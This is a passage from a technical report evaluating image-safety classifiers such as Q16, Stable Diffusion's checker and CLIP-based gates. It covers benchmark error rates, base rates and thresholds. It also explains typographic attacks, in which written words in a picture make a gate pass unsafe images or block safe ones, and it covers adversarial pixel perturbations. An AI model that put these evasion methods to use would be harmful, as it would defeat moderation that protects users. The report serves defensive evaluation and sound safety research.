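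The eighth, Q16, is close to a zero-shot gate. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting released it in 2022 to find inappropriate images in datasets. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding v with two text embeddings, one for morally positive images (t₊) and one for morally negative images (t₋), and flags the image if

$$\cos(v,t_-)>\cos(v,t_+)$$

Q16 is a softmax gate with two descriptions and a threshold of 0.5. Its developers started from ordinary sentences such as "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and repeatedly adjusted the two text embeddings to fit 2,941 labelled images. This is a form of prompt tuning, so Q16 isn't strictly zero-shot, and an operator who writes two descriptions by hand shouldn't expect the same error rates. Weaknesses in CLIP's image encoder would affect both kinds of gate.

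The labels used to tune Q16 came from people's ratings of how moral each image was. The developers used only images rated above 3.5 or below 2.5, so they did not tune Q16 on unclear cases, which make up most of UnsafeBench.

### No single direction

The table shows some of the benchmark's F1 scores.

| Category | Classifier | F1 on photographs | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
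| Sexual | NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Sexual | MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Hate | Q16 | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.630 | 0.836 |

Training data probably explain some of this. NSFW_Detector was trained on images from LAION-400M, which resemble the benchmark's photographs, while MultiHeaded was trained on 800 generated images. The safety checker's fall may also have occurred because some users made their pictures with the checker switched on. It would have blocked the unsafe pictures it detected, leaving Lexica with a disproportionate share of those it misses.

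Generated images also seem to lie closer to the classifiers' thresholds. Qu and colleagues took images that each classifier had judged correctly and changed the pixels slightly in the direction most likely to cause an error. After one step of this attack, Stable Diffusion's checker still classified 60% of the photographs correctly, but only 35% of the generated images. Q16 classified 50% of the photographs and 31% of the generated images correctly. Random noise of the same size changed almost no decisions.

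### How much of the change is the unsafe share

F1 depends on the base rate π, the share of images that are unsafe. In UnsafeBench, π is about 36% for the photographs and 44% for the generated images, and the gap can be much larger within a single category. A gate that blocks every image is a useful baseline, with an F1 of 2π/(1 + π).

| Category | Unsafe photographs | Unsafe generated images | F1 from blocking all photographs | F1 from blocking all generated images |
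|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 69% | 61% | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Hate | 22% | 10% | 0.354 | 0.178 |
| Shocking | 27% | 72% | 0.421 | 0.835 |

Q16's F1 on shocking content rises from 0.630 on photographs to 0.836 on generated images, but this is not evidence of improvement, because a gate that blocked every generated image would also score 0.836. Blocking every photograph would score only 0.421, so Q16 does show some ability to tell safe photographs from unsafe ones.

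For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker had a lower F1 score on generated images than a gate that blocks everything, and NSFW_Detector had a lower score than such a gate on both sources. An operator who retuned either classifier to maximise F1 on the generated images could therefore improve its score by setting the threshold so low that it blocks every image.

The smaller share of sexual images in Lexica can't explain the whole fall in F1, so the error rates of both the checker and NSFW_Detector must have changed. Many combinations of false-positive rate and miss rate give the checker's F1 of 0.833 on photographs, but all of them would give at least 0.77 on the generated images if the rates stayed the same. The checker actually scored 0.727. For NSFW_Detector, the minimum would be 0.72, and it scored 0.678.

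F1 is computed at a single threshold, so it can't show whether the best threshold has moved or the classifier has lost its ability to rank unsafe images above safe ones. Distinguishing the two would require AUROC for each image source, or at least false positive and false negative rates at several thresholds.

For hate, Qu and colleagues report that Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe images and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones across both sources. If those rates had been the same for each source, F1 would have been 0.60 on photographs and 0.43 on generated images, because a smaller share of the generated images are hateful. That smaller share therefore accounts for a little over half of the actual fall in F1 from 0.641 to 0.336.

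Combining these error rates with the F1 scores and image counts gives rough estimates for each source. Q16 missed about 23% of hateful photographs and 50% of hateful generated images, and it wrongly flagged about 17% of safe photographs and 16% of safe generated images. The miss rate roughly doubled while the false-positive rate barely changed, which suggests that Q16 ranked the generated images less well, though still better than chance. If all the scores had dropped by the same amount, the false-positive rate would have fallen as the miss rate rose. The estimates rest on only 44 hateful generated images, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the two combined error rates imply an overall F1 of 0.54 instead of the reported 0.533.

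CLIP's embeddings still contain much of the information needed to identify unsafe images. Qu and colleagues trained new heads on frozen CLIP embeddings using 80% of the benchmark and got an F1 of 0.859 on the remaining 20%. Flagging every image that any of the five older classifiers flagged gave an F1 of 0.607, hardly better than the 0.57 from blocking everything. This suggests that the older classifiers' errors come more from the directions they compare images with than from the encoder. But the new heads' training and test images came from the same searches, and the heads' F1 was only 0.365 on the photographs used to tune Q16.

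### Oil paintings and grids

To find out what makes generated images harder to classify, the researchers grouped the misclassified ones by CLIP embedding and looked at the image nearest the centre of each group. Many were in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures, a layout some users save their results in.

UnsafeBench then tested both features directly, starting with 40 realistic unsafe photographs, sexual or violent, that the relevant classifiers had identified correctly. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to redraw each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged each into grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. After they removed photographs whose content had changed in the process, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids got larger.

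Low resolution may explain the grid result. If CLIP receives an image 224 pixels wide, each picture in a 4-by-4 grid is only 56 pixels wide, so the encoder gets far less detail from each one.

The size of the effect is much less certain. With 17 originals, a single photograph changes the result by 6 percentage points, and 9 correct answers out of 17 would be compatible with a true rate from 28% to 77%. Testing nine variations of each photograph doesn't help much, because they all show the same scene. The test also used only originals that the classifiers had got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some of those photographs were probably near the threshold, where almost any edit could have changed the classification. A control, such as a mild blur or a change of brightness, would have shown how much of the fall was due to these borderline cases.

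All of the original images were unsafe, so the test measured misses but not false positives. If painting and tiling also lower the scores of safe images, a lower threshold for painted and tiled images could recover some of the misses. If they lower only the scores of unsafe images, a lower threshold would mostly block more harmless art.

### Q16 on rare hateful images

About 16% of the images in the hate category are unsafe, and at Q16's measured error rates about 45% of the images it flags there are hateful. A platform would normally see a much lower share. At a base rate of 1%, the precision formula gives

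$$\frac{0.01\times0.694}{0.01\times0.694+0.99\times0.166}\approx0.04$$

so about 24 of every 25 flagged images would be safe. To bring precision up to 50% at the same miss rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 16.6% to 0.7%. Ordinary safe images are probably easier than the benchmark's, which would help, but the rate would need to be more than 20 times lower.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, missed fewer hateful images (14.4%) but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. At a 1% base rate, its precision would be about 2%. GPT-4V and Q16 both missed the same 58 hateful images, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic cartoon that circulates as a meme.

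### When the labels are uncertain

These error rates treat the human labels as correct, but the annotators often disagreed. The 2024 version of UnsafeBench reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With the benchmark's mix of labels, chance agreement is about 37%, so a kappa of 0.47 means that annotators agreed about two-thirds of the time. The 2025 version gives a kappa of 0.697 and 78% agreement for exactly the same numbers of images, without explaining the difference. Both figures include the images that the researchers later dropped as "not applicable", so agreement on the remaining ones could be higher or lower.

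Wrong labels distort a gate's measured performance most when unsafe images are rare. Suppose a gate makes no mistakes, but 5% of the safe images and 5% of the unsafe ones are mislabeled. The table shows how the gate would appear to perform on 1,000 images.

| Truly unsafe images | Apparent miss rate | Apparent false-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 32% | 0.6% | 0.79 |

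In the second row, 45 safe images are labeled "unsafe", almost half as many as the 95 unsafe images labeled correctly. The gate correctly passes those 45, but the benchmark counts each one as a miss. This could explain some of Q16's lower F1 on generated hate, because only 10% of those images are unsafe.

Real label errors aren't random, however. Annotators disagree most about borderline images, which are also hard for the gate. If the annotators and the gate make the same mistake about an image, the benchmark counts the gate's answer as correct, and the measured error rate is too low.

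Uncertain labels also affect where an operator puts a threshold. Suppose the operator accepts blocking 1% of safe images, and so sets the threshold to block the 100 highest-scoring of 10,000 images labelled safe. If the 200 highest-scoring images are actually unsafe, the gate blocks no truly safe images in the sample and lets through many unsafe ones. Checking the highest-scoring "safe" images by hand before setting the threshold is worthwhile, as is reporting error rates separately for images on which the annotators agreed.

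### Newer image generators

Most of Lexica's images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Q16 and NSFW_Detector on about 20,800 images from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. People had checked that each image contained the intended risky content. The table shows the share of these images each classifier caught.

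| Content | Q16 | NSFW_Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% |
| Borderline pornography | 3.4% | 91.5% |
| Blood | 88.5% | 2.2% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% |
| Company logos | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Average over 14 categories | 47.9% | 17.1% |

The low averages mostly reflect categories that the classifiers weren't meant to cover. In its own category, NSFW_Detector missed only 2.2% of the explicit images in Zhang and colleagues' collection. It must have missed at least 15% of the sexual images among UnsafeBench's generated images, because with a lower miss rate its F1 would have exceeded 0.678 even if it had blocked every safe image. A newer generator therefore doesn't necessarily make a detector's job harder. Its pictures may look more like photographs, which could make them easier to classify, although UnsafeBench also contains more ambiguous images. Zhang and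 colleagues' collection has no safe images, so it can't show whether the high detection rate came with many false positives.

Older filters did worse when "unsafe" was defined more broadly. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 400 pictures from recent generators as safe or unsafe, where unsafe included violent, disturbing, hateful and political content as well as sexual content. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. The checker probably scored low largely because its list of concepts covers only sexual content.

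The same study shows that changing the generator can change the base rate. OpenAI's service rated 20% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo unsafe, compared with 61% of those from Janus Pro, a multimodal language model given the same detailed prompts. One reason is that the Stable Diffusion models often turned complicated prompts into garbled images, which the service nearly always rated safe. A gate with the same error rates on both models' images would have much higher precision on Janus Pro's than on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's.

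Researchers still use Q16 to compare methods for making generators safer. For example, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) pairs it with NudeNet. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it as an independent check on three versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the methods ranked in the same order, although the absolute rates of inappropriate images changed. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Q16's safety scores for violence correlated at 0.943 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o across models and settings.

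These results support using Q16 to rank methods, but an operator who uses it as a gate to block images one at a time also needs its error rates at a particular threshold. The correlation compares averages over many images, so Q16 and GPT-4o could still disagree about individual images. The correlation would also be perfect if Q16 flagged exactly twice as many images as GPT-4o in every setting.

GPT-4V was the strongest classifier in the 2024 benchmark, with an overall F1 of 0.709. It performed almost equally well on photographs (0.712) and generated images (0.707), but its F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the instruction. Newer systems have since scored higher. In the 2025 version of UnsafeBench, a LLaVA model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own images scored 0.79 on generated images from two datasets, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4V. One dataset came from the same searches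 as LLaVA's training data, but LLaVA also scored higher on the other, a set of 800 generated images, with 0.675 compared with 0.577 for GPT-4V.

Recent studies increasingly use general vision-language models to judge images. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced both Q16 and NudeNet with Qwen3-VL-8B because the older classifiers have fixed categories, and *InGuard* used the newer Qwen3.7-Plus to label its generated images. The wording of the instruction affects these models' results too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen model caught 71.0% of the risky images when given general definitions of each category, and 91.8% when told which risky details to look for in each picture. A gate in use can't be given those details, because nobody knows in advance what a new picture will contain.

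## Misleading text inside images: the SCAM tests

UnsafeBench varied the source and style of whole pictures. A few written words can also change a gate's score, even when the rest of the picture stays the same. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) showed that CLIP labels an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. The Decoder reports that the word "pizza" also made CLIP label a dog as a pizza, and that the team used RN50x4, one of the smaller early CLIP models.

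In a typographic attack, misleading words in an image make the encoder respond to the words instead of the scene. The attacker needs a pen and paper but no access to the model. CLIP probably learned to recognise words during training because the captions of web photographs often repeat the text in them, such as the writing on a shop sign or product label.

### Three versions of each photograph

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku et al., 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects with their own phones, each time placing a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word beside the object. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers then made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the note in its own colour, hiding the word but leaving the note visible. In the other, they put the word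 back digitally in a standard font.

SCAM tested 99 embedding models zero-shot. Each image had two candidate labels, the object's name and the word written in the image, and the model's prediction was the label with the higher cosine similarity to the image. The table gives the share of images for which the prediction was the object's name.

| Encoder | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
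|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (trained on LAION data) | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-L/16 (SigLIP) | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both OpenAI models did worse than chance once the word was visible. Every version of the image includes the note, so the loss must come from the writing, not the note itself. Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

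Across all 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and 36 with the digital one. The average understates the loss for models that anyone is likely to deploy, because it includes 13 small models trained on relatively little data. Their accuracy changed by less than 2 points, probably because they had barely learned to recognise words. Without them, the average loss from handwriting is about 30 points.

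### The effect of training data

Three of the models share an architecture, ViT-B/16, but were trained on versions of the same web collection that were filtered differently. The model trained without filtering named the object in 88.7% of the attacked photographs. Accuracy was 91.8% when the filter kept pairs whose captions mentioned ImageNet classes, but only 71.2% when it kept the pairs whose images and captions matched best according to OpenAI's ViT-L/14. All three models scored between 98.0% and 98.6% with the words covered, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

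Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a model trained on filtered data inherits the weakness of the encoder used in the filter. This probably happens because a picture with its own caption printed on it gets a high similarity score, so the filter keeps many such pictures and the new model learns from them to rely on the printed text. LAION selected its data with a similar filter, and LAION-trained models are also vulnerable.

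SigLIP's advantage comes only partly from its design. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP-type and CLIP-type models trained on the same data, the SigLIP models led by about 7 points, 75.8% to 69.0%. The gap between SigLIP's ViT-L/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is 46 points, so most of that gap probably has other causes, such as the training data. Model size showed no clear relation to robustness. Larger notes reduced accuracy more than smaller ones.

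### From a forced choice to a gate

Text in images can cause problems for a safety gate in three ways. Harmless words can lower the score of an unsafe image so that the gate passes it, and alarming words can raise the score of a safe image so that the gate blocks it. The words can also be the harmful content themselves, as in a picture of a slur painted on a wall.

A simplified model shows how the first two arise. Suppose an image's embedding has length 1 and a cosine of c with the unsafe description. The writing adds a component of length r, at right angles to the original embedding, and this component has a cosine of d with the unsafe description. The new score is

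$$\frac{c+rd}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

With unrelated words, d is about 0, and the score falls because the embedding also represents something else. If r is 0.5, an unsafe image's score drops from 0.21 to 0.19, which is about the level of most of the Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds. With alarming words, d is positive. If d is 0.2 and r is still 0.5, a safe image's score rises from 0.15 to 0.22.

SCAM measures which of two labels scores higher, not whether a score reaches a gate's threshold, so it does not show how often either error happens. For example, a raw cosine gate that blocks at 0.25 might receive a photograph of a gun with the word "banana" beside it. The table shows two ways the word might change the cosines.

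| | Cosine with "gun" | Cosine with "banana" | Result in a SCAM-type test | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 0.28 | 0.19 | Right | Blocks |
| With the word, case 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Wrong | Blocks |
| With the word, case 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Right | Passes |

SCAM also always includes the written word among the candidate labels, whereas a softmax gate's list would rarely contain a word like "banana". SCAM's results are therefore good evidence about which encoders respond strongly to writing, but an operator can't convert a 59-point loss of accuracy into a miss rate for the gate.

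An operator could test a gate using matched image versions, as SCAM does. The operator would take safe and unsafe images from the gate's own traffic and prepare four versions of each: the original, one with a blank note, one with a harmless word and one with an alarming word. Running the gate on all of them at its existing threshold would give a false-positive rate and a miss rate for each version. Matching also shows which decisions change. Suppose the gate blocks 900 of 1,000 unsafe images with a blank note, and the harmless word causes it to pass 120 of those 900 and block 20 of the 100 it had passed. The word has then doubled the miss rate from 10% to 20%.

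The operator should compute AUROC for each version separately and for all of them together. If a word lowers every score by 0.03, the ranking within that version doesn't change, and lowering the threshold by 0.03 would correct for the shift in that version alone. Real traffic mixes images with and without writing, so the lower threshold would also wrongly block more images without words. Some unsafe images with words now rank below safe images without them, and no single threshold can classify both correctly.

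### A simulated robot with a fixed threshold

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested a fixed cosine threshold, though for fetching objects instead of blocking them. They used a simulated household robot that has to find a named object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. They added CLIP to the robot's software, so that it treats an item as the target if the cosine between the item and the target's name is above 0.28. They chose this value from scores in a set of ordinary trials, where other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the target 0.28 to 0.30.

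They then took the 59 trials, out of 1,199, in which the robot could at least find, pick up and carry the right object without an attack. In each, they placed a sticker bearing the target's name closer to the robot's starting point than the target itself. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials, taking the sticker in 37 and a knife lying in front of a partly hidden sticker in the other 3. This result covers only cases where the robot was capable and the sticker was well placed.

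Iranmanesh and Liu report that stickers score in the same range as real targets, which is equivalent to alarming words raising a safe image's score. A threshold high enough to reject the stickers would therefore reject the targets too. The threshold had looked safe because the sample used to set it contained no stickers and showed a clear gap between 0.25 and 0.28. A competing description, such as "a note with writing on it", might separate stickers from targets, but this was not tested.

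### When the words are the harm

The third error reverses the problem, because here the gate should respond to the writing. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators for pictures containing insults, slurs and sexual terms, then ran three detectors on the results. The detectors were Stable Diffusion's safety checker; MultiHeaded, the set of trained heads from UnsafeBench; and a pipeline that extracted the text with optical character recognition (OCR) and passed it to Detoxify, a classifier for offensive text. The table shows the share of images each one flagged.

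| Generator | Safety checker | MultiHeaded | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 46% | 16% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 33% | 14% | 76% |
| Infinity | 31% | 10% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 34% | 6% | 61% |
| SDXL | 27% | 7% | 50% |

The checker has no concept for insults or slurs, and its developers did not design it to read. Kumar and colleagues attribute its partial success to CLIP's ability to connect images with text. MultiHeaded also uses CLIP embeddings but flagged far fewer images, possibly because its heads learned from pictures of unsafe scenes, while the checker compares images with embeddings of words, which are closer to images of those words in writing.

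These figures are hard to read as miss rates because generators often garble text, and some pictures may contain no legible offensive word. All three detectors did best on FLUX, which renders text most clearly, so legibility explains part of the variation. But Kumar and colleagues show misspelled words that Detoxify rated as harmless, though any human reader would recognise them. The comparison also includes no pictures with harmless text, so the false-positive rates are unknown, and a detector that flagged every picture with large lettering would have scored close to 100%.

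The task is harder still when the meaning of the text depends on the picture. "Yellow fever" on a hospital poster names a disease, but beside a picture of certain people it can be a sexual slur. A classifier given only the text can't tell the two uses apart. Many hateful memes likewise combine a caption and a picture that are each harmless alone.

### How a written word reaches the embedding

Most current CLIP encoders keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the picture. They also keep one extra token, the summary token, whose final state becomes the image's embedding. In every layer, several attention heads copy information between tokens. Each head gives every token a weight, which sets how much the head copies from that token.

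In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how writing in an image gets into the summary token. They added words to photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the summary token after each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Object accuracy rose gradually across layers, while word accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network, then climbed steeply and ended above 99% in every model.

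To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. If A<sub>t</sub> is the weight that the summary token gives to patch *t*, a head's score on one image is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t}{\sum_{\text{all }t}A_t}$$

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. When the researchers moved these heads' attention away from the patches, the encoder became less likely to choose the written word. Moving the attention back made that choice more likely, which is good evidence that the heads cause the error.

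Dyslexify, their defence, switches such heads off. It goes through the heads from the highest score down and removes a head's contribution to the summary token if doing so improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, it switched off 29 of 288 heads. Accuracy on photographs with added words rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. The largest loss on any test with ordinary images was 1.7 points, on classifying aircraft types.

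Hufe and colleagues also tested a medical model that classifies pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, a two-way decision like a gate's. Misleading words cut its accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and Dyslexify raised it to 70.9%. They report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors are missed cancers.

### Later defences and their costs

Dyslexify needs labelled images to decide which heads to remove. Two methods from 2026 find them without class labels. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), published in July, probes each head with random directions in the space of its outputs. For each direction it calculates how much extra attention to a given patch would strengthen the output,

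$$A_t\,(V_t-F)$$

where V<sub>t</sub> is what patch *t* contributes along that direction and F is the average contribution, weighted by attention. If patches with text come out well ahead of the others, the head is carrying text. The search uses 1,280 images with added words and takes less than a minute per model.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's November method. It breaks each head's output into many features and finds the images that activate each feature most. The images for a duck feature resemble one another, while those for a text feature, such as product labels, book covers and watermarks, have little in common except writing. The method suppresses heads dominated by text features. A conditional version suppresses a head only on images where the head's output is unusually strong.

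The table gives average accuracy for five encoders trained on LAION data. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 attack images. The last column covers 5,000 photographs to which an image editor added signs, speech balloons and watermarks. Defense-Prefix is an older method that learns a word-like token to put before each label.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Added signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
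| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| November method | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| November method, conditional | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The newer methods recover more accuracy than Dyslexify, with a similar or slightly larger loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The conditional version of the November method nearly eliminates this loss. Some encoders lose more than the average. The unconditional November method lowered the largest encoder's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 3 points, which the conditional version reduced to 0.4. None of the defences prevents every error. With the July method, the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 still classified 21% of the RTA-100 images as the written word, down from 39%.

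These results don't include OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was far more vulnerable in SCAM than its LAION-trained counterpart, so an operator of Stable Diffusion's checker can't assume the same gains.

The defences also make the third error worse. On a test of reading single words, Dyslexify reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy from 66% to 36% with a short list of candidates. The checker caught 27% to 46% of Kumar and colleagues' images because its encoder responds to words, so an edited encoder would probably catch fewer. The suppressed heads don't distinguish harmful words from harmless ones. In the smallest encoder, the November study identified nearly the same heads with scrambled letters as with real words, which suggests that these heads detect the appearance of writing and not its meaning.

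### Why an edited encoder needs a new threshold

None of these papers tested a gate, but one can infer from how the edits work that an operator who edits the encoder should set the threshold again. Removing a head's contribution changes the summary token, and with it every cosine the gate computes. In Liu and colleagues' November paper, the edit changed two attacked images' cosines with both the object's name and the written word.

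A small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show that the scores are unchanged. If an edit lowered all cosines by 0.04, each image would keep the same top label and accuracy would not change. But in the first worked example, every image would then score below the threshold of 0.26, and the gate would block nothing. A softmax gate would be unaffected only if all the cosines fell by the same amount.

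The conditional version should disturb fewer scores, since it acts on an image only when a head's output is more than a set number of standard deviations above its average on images without text. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 1 standard deviation would trigger each head on 16% of images without text, and a cut-off of 2 on about 2%. With several heads, more images would be affected. Their scores would jump while those of similar images stayed the same, so the operator should set the threshold on a sample large enough to include them.

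Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder alone but changes the text embeddings, so the same caution applies.

### Reading the text separately

The alternative is to remove the text from the image before scoring it. Hufe and colleagues used OCR software to find and blur text, as a comparison for their own method, Dyslexify. For the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, blurring raised accuracy on images with added words to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and it also beat Dyslexify on the other four encoders. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by no more than 0.3 points. The test probably overstates how well blurring works, because the added words were in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, which are easier to find than handwriting or neon signs.

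This suggests two checks for a safety gate. The gate scores the image with its text blurred, which limits the effect of misleading words in either direction, and a text classifier scores the extracted words for harmful content. The system blocks the image if either score is too high. The old threshold is a reasonable starting point for the image score because the encoder stays the same, but the blurred patches could shift some scores.

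The second check adds false positives. Suppose the image gate wrongly blocks 1% of safe images, a fifth of safe images contain text, and the text classifier wrongly flags 2% of those. The combined false-positive rate is then at most 1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 1.4%. The text classifier's threshold also needs to be set on the kind of writing that appears in pictures, including signs that quote an insult to condemn it.

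Running OCR on every image takes time. Hufe and colleagues found that the attention of a single head in a small CLIP model separated photographs with added words from the originals with an AUROC of 0.89, and some of the apparent errors were originals with watermarks. An operator could try using a signal like this to choose which images to run OCR on, but would miss some text.

Neither check handles a meme whose meaning depends on the words and the picture together, and blurring the words removes part of that meaning. Such images need a model that considers both. Westerhoff and colleagues tested generative vision-language models on SCAM by asking them to choose between the same two labels. The handwritten words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.7 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 8.2, but some smaller models lost 40 or more. The largest LLaVA model they tested was still 85% accurate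 with the words present, although its image encoder, a higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, was only 34% accurate when used alone. LLaVA does not use the summary token, so the patch tokens evidently retain information about the object even when the word dominates the embedding.

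## Thresholds carried from one benchmark to another

In the SCAM tests, the best generative vision-language models lost little accuracy to misleading text. A model used as a safety gate still needs a threshold for its score, however, and two studies from 2026 show how badly that threshold can transfer to new data. Weng and colleagues tested generative models that answer a written question about an input. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a generative model computes internally. Neither study tested a zero-shot embedding gate, so their error rates don't apply to one. But a threshold can fail in the same ways whatever produces the score, and an operator needs the same data to tell which failure occurred.

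### One question in fifteen wordings

Weng and colleagues required seven models to start each answer with U (unsafe) or S (safe), and used the softmax probability of U as the score. They wrote the question in 15 ways. Five wordings allow only the letter, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow a continuation in a set format. The task and the meaning of the letters stay the same, so a reliable score would change little between wordings.

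Scores varied widely with the wording. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input with an average score of 0.5 could easily get 0.3 with one wording and 0.7 with another. The permitted format explained little of this variation, since 87% of the variance was between wordings that permitted the same format.

Averaging the 15 scores produced better probabilities. Weng and colleagues measured the probabilities with the average of −log p for the correct label, the same penalty that temperature scaling minimises. The averaged score had a lower penalty than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though they chose that wording using the test labels. Averaging three wordings typically achieved 60% of the improvement, and averaging seven achieved 83%. Each extra wording requires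 another run of the model.

Averaging did less for the ranking of inputs. Its AUROC was higher than the median wording's in only 9 of the 14 combinations.

Choosing a wording based on its probabilities can make the ranking much worse. For Gemma 3, a Google model, the wording with the lowest penalty on training data had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, while the median wording reached 0.77. The chosen wording made more mistakes than most but was less confident about them, so its penalty was lower.

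### A 5% limit on a second benchmark

Weng and colleagues set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the safe images among UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images. They then applied the same thresholds to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, a benchmark of 4,031 inputs that each combine an image with a written request. The table shows averages over the seven models. "Detected" is the share of unsafe inputs flagged, or 1 minus the miss rate.

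| Score | UnsafeBench: false positives | UnsafeBench: detected | HoliSafe-Bench: false positives | HoliSafe-Bench: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Wording chosen for its probabilities | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Wording chosen for detection at the 5% limit | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

False positives slightly exceeded the limit on new images from the same benchmark, but roughly tripled on the other benchmark. Individual models varied far more than these averages. On HoliSafe-Bench, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% with averaging, and from 0.4% to 52.1% with the wording chosen for its probabilities.

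For one model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, the choice of wording alone determined whether the gate was far too strict or too lax. Its false-positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 25.0% with averaging, 52.1% with the wording chosen for its probabilities, and 1.4% with the wording chosen for detection. On the training data, all three rates had been within a fraction of a percentage point of 5%.

Calibrating the scores on UnsafeBench's labels did not bring false positives on HoliSafe-Bench back within the limit. After calibration, the false positive rate averaged 17.4% for the averaged score and 19.5% for a single wording. For the averaged score, calibration kept the inputs in the same order, so it changed none of the 127,428 decisions compared.

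Most of this failure looks like a threshold shift. The averaged score's mean AUROC across the seven models fell only from 0.76 on UnsafeBench to 0.70 on HoliSafe-Bench. If thresholds were reset to give exactly 5% false positives on each benchmark, the score would detect 26.8% of unsafe inputs on UnsafeBench and 21.2% on HoliSafe-Bench. Resetting them would therefore remove the excess false positives and leave a moderate loss of detection.

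The question also changed slightly between benchmarks. On UnsafeBench it was about the content alone, while on HoliSafe-Bench it was about the image and the request together. Since small changes in wording move the scores so much, this difference may have caused some of the shift.

### Two failures that look alike on safe data

Suppose a raw cosine gate with a threshold of 0.26 blocked 5% of safe images and 80% of unsafe ones in testing. Its operator moves it to a new website and labels 100 safe and 100 unsafe images from there. To keep the arithmetic simple, only three scores occur. In a threshold shift, the results might look like this:

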